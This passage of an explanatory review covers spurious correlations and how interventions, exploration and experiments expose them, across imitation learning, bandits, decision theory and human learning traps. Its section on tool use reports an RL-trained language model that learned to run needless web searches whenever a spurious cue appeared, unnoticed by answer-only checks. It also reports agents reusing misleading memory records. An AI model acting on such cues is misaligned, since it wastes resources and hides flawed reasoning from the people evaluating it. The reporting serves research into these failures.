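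Measuring the variance online after every random change would have taken too long, so Javed and colleagues used an offline estimate. They took one batch of examples from each kind of period, fitted a separate linear predictor to each batch and added up the squared differences between the two sets of weights. This requires knowing which period the examples came from, and the online method was designed to work without that information. Over 100 random changes, the offline and online measures had a correlation of 0.91, so the substitution seems reasonable. Still, the image result does not demonstrate that a learner can construct stable features online.

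As a check, they fixed the colour's reliability at 85% throughout learning and ran the image version again. The network now kept the colour, and scored 84% in the part it had seen and 14% in the unseen part. The colour was still an effect of the label, not a cause, but its correlation with the label no longer changed. The method detects changes in correlation, so it finds a non-causal feature only if that feature's correlation with the label changes during learning.

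None of these experiments tests active exploration, because the learner cannot seek out informative conditions. It has a single action, which sometimes changes the digit, and the colour's reliability switches by itself.

### A cause that the definition counts as spurious

The definition can also count a true cause as spurious. Let A be watering a seed, B be warm weather and Y be germination, and suppose that

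P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.3B

The gardener waters some of the seeds without regard to the weather. Over the season, the share of warm days rises from 20% to 80%. Among watered seeds, the germination rate rises with it:

Early: E[Y | A = 1] = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66

Late: E[Y | A = 1] = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84

Watering raises the chance of germination by 0.4 on every day of the year, but it is spurious by the definition because E[Y | A = 1] has changed. The definition uses only the watered seeds. The germination rate of unwatered seeds also rises, from 0.26 to 0.44, and the difference between the two groups stays at 0.4.

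Javed and colleagues say that, in a linear model, checking their definition is equivalent to checking whether the feature's weight is stable. In this example the two checks can give different results, depending on what else the model contains. The table gives the weight on watering in the best-fitting model, early in the season and in two versions of the late season. In the second version, the gardener has begun to favour warm days, so 80% of the watered seeds get a warm day, but still only 20% of the others do.

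| What the model contains | Early | Late, watering unrelated to weather | Late, watering mostly on warm days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| A and a constant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| A, B and a constant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Javed and colleagues' weighted sum has no constant. If A is the only feature, its weight therefore tracks E[Y | A = 1], which changes with the weather, and the method would wrongly flag watering as possibly spurious. Adding a constant fixes this while watering is unrelated to the weather, because the constant rises from 0.26 to 0.44 and the weight on A stays the same. Once the two are related, the weight on A stays at 0.4 only if the model also includes B. A learner with no record of the weather cannot tell from the drifting weight whether watering is spurious or another cause has become more common.

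The gardener could find out by tossing a coin for each seed to decide whether to water it. Watering would again be unrelated to the weather, and the difference between watered and unwatered seeds would be 0.4 in any season.

### Features that do not last

Lesort (2022) notes in *Continual Feature Selection* that a learner can assume that any feature that stops working is spurious if the good features are always visible, but otherwise that feature may have been good. Unlike Javed's group and this report, Lesort calls a feature "spurious" if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. A *local* spurious feature correlates with the label in one task but not across all the tasks that a learner will meet. For example, a learner that has seen only red cars and white bicycles could tell them apart by colour, but this will stop working when it meets white cars.

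Mixing old examples with new ones helps with this kind of feature, whereas shuffling made the method of Javed's group fail. The results are compatible because mixing exposes a correlation that reverses or disappears but hides one that only varies in strength. If cars are red and bicycles white in the first task and the colours are reversed in the second, colour predicts nothing in the mixture. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one period and 90% in another, it still predicts the label 85% of the time in the mixture.

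Changing conditions are also not enough if the learner replaces one misleading feature with another. Lesort trained networks on ten tasks in a row. Each task was to separate photographs of animals from other photographs, mostly of vehicles. Every training image had a small coloured square whose colour identified the correct group, and each task used new colours. On test images without squares, average accuracy stayed below 70%, even with methods designed to find invariant features. A network trained on images without squares reached 97%.

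### Acting against the usual pattern

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) tested a learner that looks for informative conditions itself. Their opening example is a person who has heard a rooster crow before every sunrise and might come to rely on the crowing to predict sunrise. If that person moves somewhere without roosters, the sun still rises.

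In the experiments, the learner plays a game on a small grid, where it must eat food to stay alive and can collect keys to open chests. On two of the three maps, it usually picks up a key before it eats, so it nearly always has a key when its health goes up. A model trained on these games wrongly learns that keys improve health. To expose the error, the learner has to spend its key on a chest and then eat without one, which it can do on the same map and under the same rules.

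Volodin and colleagues call such behaviour an intervention, but it does not quite meet Woodward's conditions. The player's health falls with every time step, so walking to the chest affects health in a way that doesn't involve keys. This is not a problem as long as the model also tracks time.

A few games in which the player happens to eat without a key may not be enough to expose the misleading feature, because the signal of the true cause is noisy. The game sometimes shows food where there is none, so "food in view and a key in hand" can predict a rise in health better than "food in view" alone. If the signal of the true cause is wrong in a share p of cases and the misleading feature is wrong in a smaller share q, a model that relies on only one of them will make fewer errors with the misleading feature. The brake light was the better predictor for the same reason, since it was wrong in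 3% of the recorded seconds and the network misjudged hazards in 5%.

The size of q depends on how the learner behaves. Volodin and colleagues describe a simple world in which a player reaches the informative state only after choosing the right one of two actions n times in a row. A player that acts at random reaches it in about 1 in 2ⁿ games. If p is 5%, random play is enough when n is 4 (q is about 6%) but not when n is 5 (q is about 3%). A player that goes there deliberately can choose how large to make q.

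Without such noise, random behaviour would be enough in principle. Volodin and colleagues prove that if only the true graph fits the data perfectly under every way of playing, then data from random play will identify it. Random play has some chance of producing every possible sequence of actions, and a model that must fit perfectly can be ruled out by a single case it gets wrong. They add that this could take too long in practice.

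The experiments fit this reasoning. On a map that changed at random from game to game, random play was enough to find the true graph. On the two maps where the player usually had a key when it ate, random play and ordinary play for points almost never found it. Players rewarded for finding flaws in the current model discovered the true graph more often. A hand-written program gave the learner the relevant quantities, such as the number of keys, so the experiments do not show that the learner could have picked them out of the raw images.

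### Causal confusion in imitation learning

The dashboard light example comes from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. The trained network is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each observation.

Features like the light are common in imitation learning because actions have consequences that appear in later observations. Past events affect the present observation and, through it, the expert's next action. They are therefore confounders, which make irrelevant parts of the observation correlate with what the expert does. These correlations may never matter in ordinary prediction, because the test data come from the same source as the training data. But an imitation learner takes over from the expert, and its own actions then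 determine what it sees.

One symptom of the problem is that the learner performs worse when given extra information. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two networks, one of which also received the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's actions better than the other, but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the number of collisions varied widely.

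*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* deliberately added a spurious feature to five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The feature was the expert's previous action, which was included in each observation and appeared in the video games as a number in the corner of the screen. Networks trained with this feature predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When they had to act for themselves, they needed many more demonstrations to match networks trained without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra number played worse than the one without it, even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

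#### Why the recordings were not enough

A statistician might try to identify the causes from the recordings by asking whether a feature still says anything about the expert's action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. They measured in bits how much each feature reveals about the action:

| Feature | Alone | Once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
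| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The previous action alone gives more information about the expert's action than one of the two true causes does. Once the past is known, all three variables add almost no information, so the test would indicate that none of them is a cause. This happens because the present state in this task follows exactly from the previous state and action. Standard methods for inferring a graph from data assume that such exact dependence does not occur, but it is common in imitation learning. For example, the past fully determines anything in view that never changes, such as the frame of the car.

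#### Searching among causal graphs

The solution of de Haan and colleagues has two stages. In the first, they train a policy for every possible causal graph. Each feature may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so n features give 2ⁿ graphs. A row of zeros and ones, G, represents a graph, with a 1 for each feature that is a cause. A single network receives G and the features, with all features marked 0 blanked out:

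π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ means multiplying each feature by its entry in G. During training, G changes at random, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any set of features. In the car example, it would learn one policy that uses the light, one that uses the hazards, one that uses both and one that uses neither.

In the second stage, the learner acts in order to find out which graph is right, which the paper calls *targeted intervention*. It can do this in two ways:

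- By querying the expert. The learner runs a mixture of the policies, picks out the situations in which they disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. Graphs whose policies agree with the expert get a higher score.
- By acting alone. The learner chooses a graph, follows its policy for one episode (a complete run of the task) and uses the total reward as the graph's score. The expert does not have to be present.

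Thirty features give over a billion possible graphs, too many to try them all. The learner therefore assumes that a graph's score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each of its features, which leaves only 31 numbers to estimate. It estimates these from the graphs it has tried, then tries promising graphs more often.

In the example, a car that follows the light never brakes and soon hits something, unlike a car that follows the hazards. The learner finds this out without touching the light's wiring. Both forms of targeted intervention are therefore like tapping the brake, because the learner's own actions lead to situations that expose the spurious feature, and it doesn't set the feature directly.

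#### Results

In MountainCar and Hopper, a learner that acted alone performed nearly as well, within tens of episodes, as a network that had never had the misleading feature. De Haan and colleagues checked that the learner had chosen the true causes and left out the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a rival method that makes the learner's behaviour resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper.

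Querying the expert also identified the right graph in these two tasks with few queries. DAgger, the standard method that queries an expert, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. But acting alone led to better final performance than querying, which did not work in the video games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between agreeing with an expert and playing well.

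The graph with the highest reward contains the features that are useful for the task, which may not be the causes of the expert's behaviour. If an expert driver always slowed down outside her favourite café, the café would be one of those causes, but a car that ignored it would drive just as well. The useful features and the causes are the same only if the expert acts for good reasons. This was roughly true in these tasks, where the expert was a program trained to earn rewards.

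In the video games, the learner first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 values. In Pong and UpNDown, it then did as well, solely by acting in the games, as a learner that played without the misleading number on the screen. It also improved clearly in Enduro. In Pong, the parts of the picture it marked as causes included the ball and the paddles but not the misleading number.

The method needs features that correspond to separate things in the world. When de Haan and colleagues replaced each of MountainCar's three features with a mixture of all three, the score after 30 episodes of acting fell from −137 to −145, and the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. Any set of mixed features that contains the true causes also contains some of the previous action.

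### Later work on imitation

Letting an imperfect policy take control can be dangerous, and an expert may not be available to answer questions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids both problems by using the fact that experimenters can usually choose how a task begins.

After the first moment, nearly everything in a task shares a common past and therefore correlates. A starting state that the experimenter chooses at random has no such past. In the car example, the experimenter would place pedestrians at random before each run and let the expert drive from there. The pedestrians' positions would correlate with her braking but not with whether the dashboard light was on at the start. Pfrommer and colleagues keep a feature only if some part of the starting state correlates both with that feature and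 with one of the expert's actions soon afterwards, and they hide all other features from the learner.

The experimenter sets the state of the world, not the feature, so this test can miss a spurious feature. For example, a feature that reflects the pedestrians' positions would pass even if the expert never looked at it. The opposite error is less of a concern, because Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that the expert uses. They assume, among other things, that the expert attends only to features that reflect the true state of the task.

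The experiments used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. Each picture the learner saw included a coloured mark that showed the previous action. The method did far better than ordinary behavioural cloning on both tasks. On the cart task, it came close to the performance of learners for whom a person had covered the mark. On the arm task a gap remained, probably because the program that turned pictures into features had not cleanly separated the mark from the rest of the picture.

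All of these methods assume that the learner can see the misleading feature and the true causes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) considers causes missing from the recordings. In its example, a program learns to set air fares from an expert's past prices. The expert knew about seasonal demand, which the data omit. Changes in operating costs also affected the prices, but the expert did not know about them when she set the profit margin.

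Their method uses only a fixed set of recordings, with no exploration. It relies on the assumption that an unrecorded disturbance, such as a rise in costs, dies away after a known number of steps, k. Anything that happened more than k steps ago is then independent of the present disturbance but still helps to predict the present state, so it can serve as an instrument. The learner looks for a policy whose errors average zero whatever the older history was:

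E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

Here a_t is the recorded action, h_t is the history up to the present, and h_{t−k} is the history up to k steps ago. In the air-fare task and three simulated robot tasks, this method worked better than methods that dealt with only one of the two kinds of missing cause. It worked less well as k grew, because older history is less informative about the present.

The method also assumes that the disturbance simply adds to the expert's action, which Shao and colleagues consider unrealistic in much of healthcare. Researchers generally cannot confirm the value of k from the recordings either. If k is too small, the older history is still related to the disturbance, so it is not a valid instrument. Earlier work had shown that querying the expert during learning can deal with hidden causes, but Shao and colleagues designed their method for the many settings where the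 expert cannot be queried.

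## When does exploration fail to expose one?

The learners described so far eventually encountered a situation in which the misleading correlation no longer held. Others explore for a long time without encountering such a situation, or encounter one but have no reason to change.

### When the choice of action follows a hidden state

A gambler who has played each of two slot machines a thousand times might seem to know which one pays better. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino where such experience can mislead. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half of the time, regardless of who is playing. Sober gamblers prefer machine 1 when the lights are steady and machine 2 when they blink. Drunk gamblers prefer the reverse, and none of them is aware of the pattern. The casino knows about it, and its machines can sense who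 is drunk, so it sets the chances of winning as follows:

| Situation | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Gambler's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights steady | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights steady | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

The four situations are equally common, so gamblers who choose for themselves win (10% + 20%)/2 = 15% of the time on either machine. The law in this story requires a 30% win rate. Inspectors pay gamblers to play a machine picked at random, and find that machine 1 pays out (10% + 50% + 40% + 20%)/4 = 30% of the time, as does machine 2. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only half as often.

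Here a gambler would not prefer the wrong machine, because both look equally bad. With a second set of payouts in the same paper, gamblers who follow their inclinations win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2. When a coin flip chooses the machine, they win 35% of the time on machine 1 and 37.5% on machine 2. A gambler who played both machines many times by inclination would wrongly conclude that machine 1 was far better, and would grow more confident with further play. This gambler is exploring but not intervening, because drunkenness and the lights affect both the choice of machine and the chance of winning.

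Randomisation corrects the mistake about machine 1, but it also discards useful information. In both versions of the casino, gamblers would do best to play the machine they were *not* about to choose, which would win 45% of the time on average. To discover this, a learner has to compare the values of

E(Y_{X=a} | X = x)

which is the average payout from playing machine a among people who were about to play machine x. Bareinboim and colleagues propose stopping gamblers just before they play, recording which machine they intended to use, and only then randomising.

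They tested this idea with *Thompson sampling*, a standard method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. In simulations of the first casino, the ordinary method won about 150 fewer times in 1,000 plays than it would have by always choosing the best machine, which is no better than tossing a coin. A version that took the gambler's intention into account fell short by only 11 wins. A third version fell short by less than one win on average, because it also started with the win rates of ordinary customers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that those win rates show what happens when people follow their inclinations, so the learner only has to find out what happens when they don't.

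This remedy requires a learner that can recognise what it is inclined to do and then act against it. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical, and suggests using records of whether patients followed their prescriptions. In its example, rich patients are healthier anyway and always take a treatment, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. Anyone who takes the treatment without a prescription must be rich, so the record partly reveals the hidden state. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) develops the original idea into a general account of learners that consider their own intended actions, and analyses the trade-off between reaching the best decision and leaving the agent free to choose.

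### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists discuss a similar problem. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. With invented numbers, 20% of people have the lesion. Of those, 80% smoke and 40% get cancer. Among everyone else, 20% smoke and 2% get cancer. Half of all smokers then have the lesion, compared with about 6% of non-smokers, so the cancer rates are

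Smokers: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 21%

Non-smokers: 0.06 × 0.4 + 0.94 × 0.02 ≈ 4%

*Evidential decision theory* rates an act by the outcomes to expect given that one performs it, P(Y | X = x), so it appears to recommend that someone who enjoys smoking give it up. *Causal decision theory* uses P(Y | do(X = x)), which is 9.6% whether or not the person smokes, so it recommends smoking. Many philosophers regard the case as a counterexample to the evidential theory, because giving up smoking would be evidence that the person doesn't have the lesion but wouldn't remove it if they did.

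Defenders of evidential decision theory, notably the philosopher Ellery Eells, answer with the *tickle defence*. They argue that the lesion can affect a deliberate choice only by producing a desire, or "tickle", that the person can notice. Suppose everyone with the lesion feels this tickle and nobody else does. A person who feels it already has a 40% chance of cancer, and deciding to smoke is no further evidence of cancer. The tickle screens off the act from the lesion, so smoking is the right choice under the evidential theory too. The casino remedy uses the same reasoning, with the gambler's inclination as the tickle. However, the choice of machine still matters once the inclination is known, whereas smoking has no effect on anyone's chance of cancer.

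The reply fails if the lesion also affects the choice in a way the person can't notice. For example, the lesion might also weaken resolve, while some people without it feel the same desire for other reasons. Among people who feel the desire, those who give in would then be more likely to have the lesion. Exploration has the same problem, because someone who takes up smoking for a year "to see what happens" can't be sure that the lesion didn't prompt the experiment unless they let a coin decide.

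### When the learner stops looking

More play would not help a gambler who always follows their inclination. In other cases more experience would help, but the learner's false belief keeps them from getting it. Someone who hears a boring talk at a lecture series may never go back, and so never discover that the series is usually good. The opposite error tends to correct itself, since a person who happens to hear the one good talk in a dull series will return and be disappointed. Denrell and March named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*.

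Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, argue that selective attention can produce a similar effect even when nothing is random. In their experiment, 101 people played a beekeeper visiting hives of cartoon bees. The bees came in 16 varieties, which differed in their legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. Only bees with a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and stripes, were dangerous. Harvesting honey earned two cents if the bees were friendly and cost ten cents if they were dangerous. Players could also avoid a hive, which cost nothing. One group learned whether the bees were dangerous only when they harvested, while the other group learned this at every hive.

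A player who has been stung by striped bees with two legs might decide to avoid all bees with two legs. This rule never leads to a sting, so nothing alerts the player to the mistake, but it gives up a third of the friendly bees. After 64 visits, the players took a test without feedback:

| | Feedback only after harvesting | Feedback every time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.5% | 81.5% |
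| Agreement with a one-feature rule | 83% | 74% |
| Identified the two relevant features | 23% | 40% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (true share 25%) | 36% | 28% |

A player who followed the true rule perfectly would agree with a one-feature rule on 75% of visits, so the first group's 83% suggests that its errors were systematic, not just random. The differences in the last two rows are less certain because each narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

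The number of legs affects the danger in this game in combination with stripes, so it is not strictly a spurious feature. The false belief is that it is sufficient by itself. But avoidance could also keep a player from correcting a false belief about a feature with no effect. A player who avoided every bee with antennae would never see that antennae make no difference.

To help identify the mechanism, Rich and Gureckis simulated category learning with a model that gradually shifts its attention to features that have been useful. The model fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the bees it approached, but escaped when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected bees. The problem was therefore that the model's beliefs determined which information it received, not that it received too little.

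Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a *learning trap* as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In their experiments, only about a fifth of the people who had to approach a bee to learn about it found the correct two-feature rule, and about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. Most people who received feedback every time found the correct rule. Several changes that the researchers expected to help did not prevent the trap. *The role of attentional processes*, an eye-tracking study with 324 participants, also found that many people used a single feature and missed rewards.

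Falling into the trap is not always irrational. Take a player in the 2015 game who is 90% sure that a certain kind of bee is dangerous. Trying one costs ten cents if the player is right. If the player is wrong, it earns two cents now and on every later visit to bees of that kind. With m visits left, including this one, the expected gain in cents is

0.1 × 2m − 0.9 × 10

which is positive only if m is more than 45. The whole game includes just 16 visits to each combination of the two relevant features. At 70% confidence, 12 visits would be enough, so testing would pay only early in the game.

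#### Children and adults

If the trap comes from avoiding losses, people who mind losses less should learn more. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) tested this with a simpler game. Players decided which of 16 blocks to put on a machine. A "zaff" earned one sticker (or one star, for adults), and any other block lost two. Each block was black or white and striped or spotted, and only one of the four combinations was not a zaff. In the first study, 10% of the 42 adults answered by the correct rule and 69% by a rule based on one feature.

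A later study compared 64 children aged four to seven with 45 adults. Before seeing each of the first four results, the players guessed whether the block was a zaff. The guesses did not differ detectably by age, but what players did with them differed greatly:

| | Age 4–5 | Age 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried a block they expected to be costly | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Share of all zaffs tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
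| Stickers or stars at the end | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

The first row gives estimates from a statistical model. The odds of finding the two-feature rule, rather than a one-feature rule, were about ten times as high for the youngest children as for adults. Once Liquin and Gopnik took into account how many blocks each player had tried, age made no further difference. In another experiment, children who saw the kind of evidence adults usually generate learned like adults, and adults who saw children's evidence learned like children. This supports the view that children and adults differ mainly in their willingness to explore.

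The youngest children learned the most but ended with the fewest stickers, as one might expect in a short game where testing a block could lose stickers. Their advantage in learning did not clearly extend to blocks of a new colour. The adults played online for about two cents a star, while the children played in person for stickers, so age may not fully explain why they treated losses differently.

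#### Escaping a trap

The same mechanism can affect an employer. A firm that rejects every applicant with a certain attribute never sees how well they would have done the job. It could get evidence by hiring a few such applicants at random or by following their careers at other firms.

Programs can build up a similar bias. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines language-model agents, which act in several steps and store records of their actions. An agent that acts on a false cue records the action and may later retrieve that record as a reason to act the same way. In simulated household tasks, one model completed 52% of ordinary tasks without a memory and 86% with one. On tasks designed to trigger misleading patterns from an unrecorded common cause, memory also raised its rate of reasoning from those patterns from 7% to 77%. These latter rates measure how readily an agent uses misleading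 records, not whether the habit grows over time. After a misleading retrieval, accuracy sometimes partly recovered in later steps, so the errors do not always reinforce themselves.

### When no available action separates the features

Even a learner that keeps looking may have no action that separates two features. Suppose a gardener wants to know whether light or warmth makes a flower open, but has only an old-fashioned bulb on a dimmer. If d is the setting of the dimmer, light and warmth both equal d in suitable units, and the opening of the flower is

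Y = a · light + b · warmth = (a + b) · d

The gardener can measure a + b with any precision and still learn nothing about a or b separately. If only warmth matters, light is a spurious feature, but the gardener can't discover this by adjusting the dimmer. They would need a new kind of action, such as putting a heater in a dark room. Cholesterol researchers had a similar problem with drugs that both raised HDL and lowered LDL.

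Partial separation may not be enough in practice. If light and warmth had a correlation of 0.99, a linear regression would need about 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50 times as many observations to estimate each effect as precisely as if the two varied independently.

In other cases the decisive condition exists but is practically impossible to reach, like a game state that random play almost never finds. The test may also be too dangerous, as when doctors suspect a substance is poisonous. Animals face this danger in places people have changed quickly, where some approach or even prefer toxic things. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that learning cannot always be expected to correct such errors. For example, an animal cannot learn from its first mistake if that mistake kills it.

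Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment or a simulator instead. But a simulator is built on its designers' beliefs about what causes what. If they programmed a feature to have no effect, a learner that finds no effect in the simulator has only confirmed their assumption.

### When the reward never penalises the mistake

A learner can also reach the right kind of situation and make the mistake without being penalised. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Spurious Tool Use*, using a language model trained by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. The model could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is more useful. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, regardless of how the model reached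 it.

In the main experiment, the researchers added a cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. One cue was a line that looked like a web-index label, another was the word "reference" as a tag, and a third was an instruction to put the answer between markers. None of them made a search more or less necessary. The model explored by trying eight answers to each question. But it could vary only its own behaviour, not the question, so it couldn't separate the cue from the type of question.

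Yang and colleagues tested what the model had learned by giving it each problem with and without the cue. This is a proper intervention on the cue, because nothing else in the problem changes. The table shows how often the model searched the web on two sets of mathematics problems that could be solved without searching.

| Cue in training | Harder problems (DeepMath), with / without cue | School problems (GSM8K), with / without cue |
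|---|---|---|
| Answer markers | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

Before training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of these problems, with or without a cue. After training, it searched needlessly on two in five school problems with the web-index label. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so someone who checked only the final answers would hardly have noticed the needless searches.

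The expected reward for a problem x shows why training does not remove the habit:

P(R = 1 | x) = Σ_T π(T | x) · P(R = 1 | x, T)

Here π(T | x) is the probability that the model chooses tool T. If a needless search does no harm, P(R = 1 | x, T) is the same with and without it. The expected reward then does not depend on how often the model searches, so training does not discourage needless searches.

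In the main experiment, the model never saw a cue on a mathematics problem during training, so it had no opportunity to make the mistake. For the answer markers, Yang and colleagues varied how often the cue appeared on mathematics problems. When 80% of the questions with the cue were factual and the rest were mathematical, the cue still raised needless searches on the harder problems by 11.7 percentage points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. Seeing some counterexamples was therefore not enough to prevent the effect, although the exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers trained the model only once for each condition.

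Cues that suggested code, such as the header of a programming notebook, had little effect when added to the mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited competence. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed at 45–50% on mathematics, so it had not learned to use code reliably enough for a cue to become linked to that use. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The competence explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two kinds of task, one modestly sized model and 30 training steps.

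As a remedy, another language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and 0.5 was subtracted from the reward for each unnecessary use. Searches on the mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with no general loss of accuracy there. These problems never need a search, so the result does not show whether the penalty would also discourage useful searches. Unlike adding the misleading cue to more mathematics problems, the penalty can be applied without knowing which cue is misleading. But the judge must correctly identify which tools a problem requires, which is what the original training was supposed to teach.

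### What exploration can refute but not certify

A learner that avoids all these failures and finds no condition that breaks a relation still can't conclude that there is none. A claim of stability covers every condition in a set, so a single well-established exception refutes it, but successful tests don't show that the relation holds in untested conditions. The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to his account of science.

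If the conditions are a random sample, statistics can limit how often the relation is likely to fail. After 100 successes in 100 such conditions, a learner can be 95% confident that the relation fails in no more than about 3% of the conditions it sampled from, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. This limit doesn't apply to kinds of condition outside the range it sampled from, such as days on which somebody moves a barometer's needle.

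The asymmetry is reversed for causal claims. If setting a feature changes the target, one sound experiment is enough to establish that the feature is a cause, at least under those conditions and barring statistical error. Finding no change does not prove that the feature is never a cause, because a different value or background might have revealed an effect. Moving a barometer's needle a thousand times without changing the weather convinces us that the needle is not a cause largely because we also know how barometers work.

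To go further, a learner has to assume something about the conditions it has not tried. It might assume that they come from the same population as those it has sampled, or that effects are linear, so that results at a few values extend to others. It might also assume that it knows every mechanism that could change and has already seen the effect of changing each one. Further exploration could refute any of these assumptions but not prove them. Dealing with hidden confounders also requires assumptions, even with unlimited data. Shao and colleagues note that if an unrecorded disturbance does more than add to an expert's actions, researchers generally cannot determine the causal effect exactly and can at best calculate upper and lower bounds for it.

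## How many experiments are needed, and how should they be chosen?

Ordinary records already answer some causal questions, so the number of experiments a learner needs depends first on what observation leaves open.

### What observation alone can settle

Suppose an observer has daily records of a barometer's reading (X), the air pressure (Z) and rain (Y), all from the dry climate described earlier, and the barometer errs on 10% of days. The reading and the rain are correlated, but among days with the same pressure they are not. This *conditional independence* is evidence that no arrow joins the reading and the rain directly. It does not show which way the other arrows point, because three different graphs produce it:

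| Graph | X and Y overall | X and Y once Z is known |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Z → Y | Correlated | Independent |
| Fork: X ← Z → Y | Correlated | Independent |
| Reversed chain: X ← Z ← Y | Correlated | Independent |
| Collider: X → Z ← Y | Independent | Correlated |

The fork is the true graph. But a chain, in which the barometer controls the pressure, would produce the same records if the reading were "low" on 26% of days and the pressure were then low with probability 0.69 after a low reading and 0.03 after a high one. Observing more days in that climate therefore could not help us choose between the graphs. But if someone held the needle at "low", the chance of rain would be 24% under the fork and 58% under the chain. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives a linear version of this example, in which only one of the three graphs implies any effect.

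The collider has a different pattern. For example, rain and a street-cleaning lorry both wet the pavement. They may be unrelated overall, but when the pavement is wet, the absence of one makes the other more likely. No other graph of three variables has this pattern, so observation can identify the collider's arrows.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two causes are not linked. *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts the 25 possible graphs of three variables into 11 classes. Only the three colliders and the graph with no arrows are alone in their classes.

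Inferring a causal graph from independences requires two assumptions. The *Markov assumption* is that a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything it does not affect. *Faithfulness* is that the data contain no independences other than those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails if effects cancel, as when P raises Y directly and lowers it equally through Q. It also fails for a perfect barometer, whose reading screens off the pressure from the rain although the fork implies no such independence. Ni adds that near-cancellation is also a problem when data are limited, because a nearly cancelled effect can look like no effect.

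Even a collider supports a weaker conclusion if the records may omit common causes (hidden confounders). The lorry's visits and the wet pavement could then be correlated because something unrecorded affects both. The observer can still infer that the wet pavement causes neither the rain nor the lorry's visits, but can't infer that either of them wets the pavement.

With stronger assumptions, we can learn more from the same records. Suppose a cause is +1 or −1 at random, and its effect is the cause plus independent noise that is also +1 or −1. If we predict the effect from the cause, the error is just the noise, which is independent of the cause. If we predict the cause from the effect, the best straight line is half the effect. The error is then 0 when the effect is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when the effect is 0, so its size depends on the effect. This asymmetry shows which variable is the cause.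 It disappears if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, and a hidden common cause can make the test give the wrong answer.

### Bounds on the number of experiments

Eberhardt and colleagues asked how many experiments would always be enough to find the whole causal graph of N variables. They assumed faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no feedback, and enough data to know every independence exactly. They also assumed the researcher could randomise any variable. If each experiment randomises at most one variable, the answer is N − 1 for any N above two.

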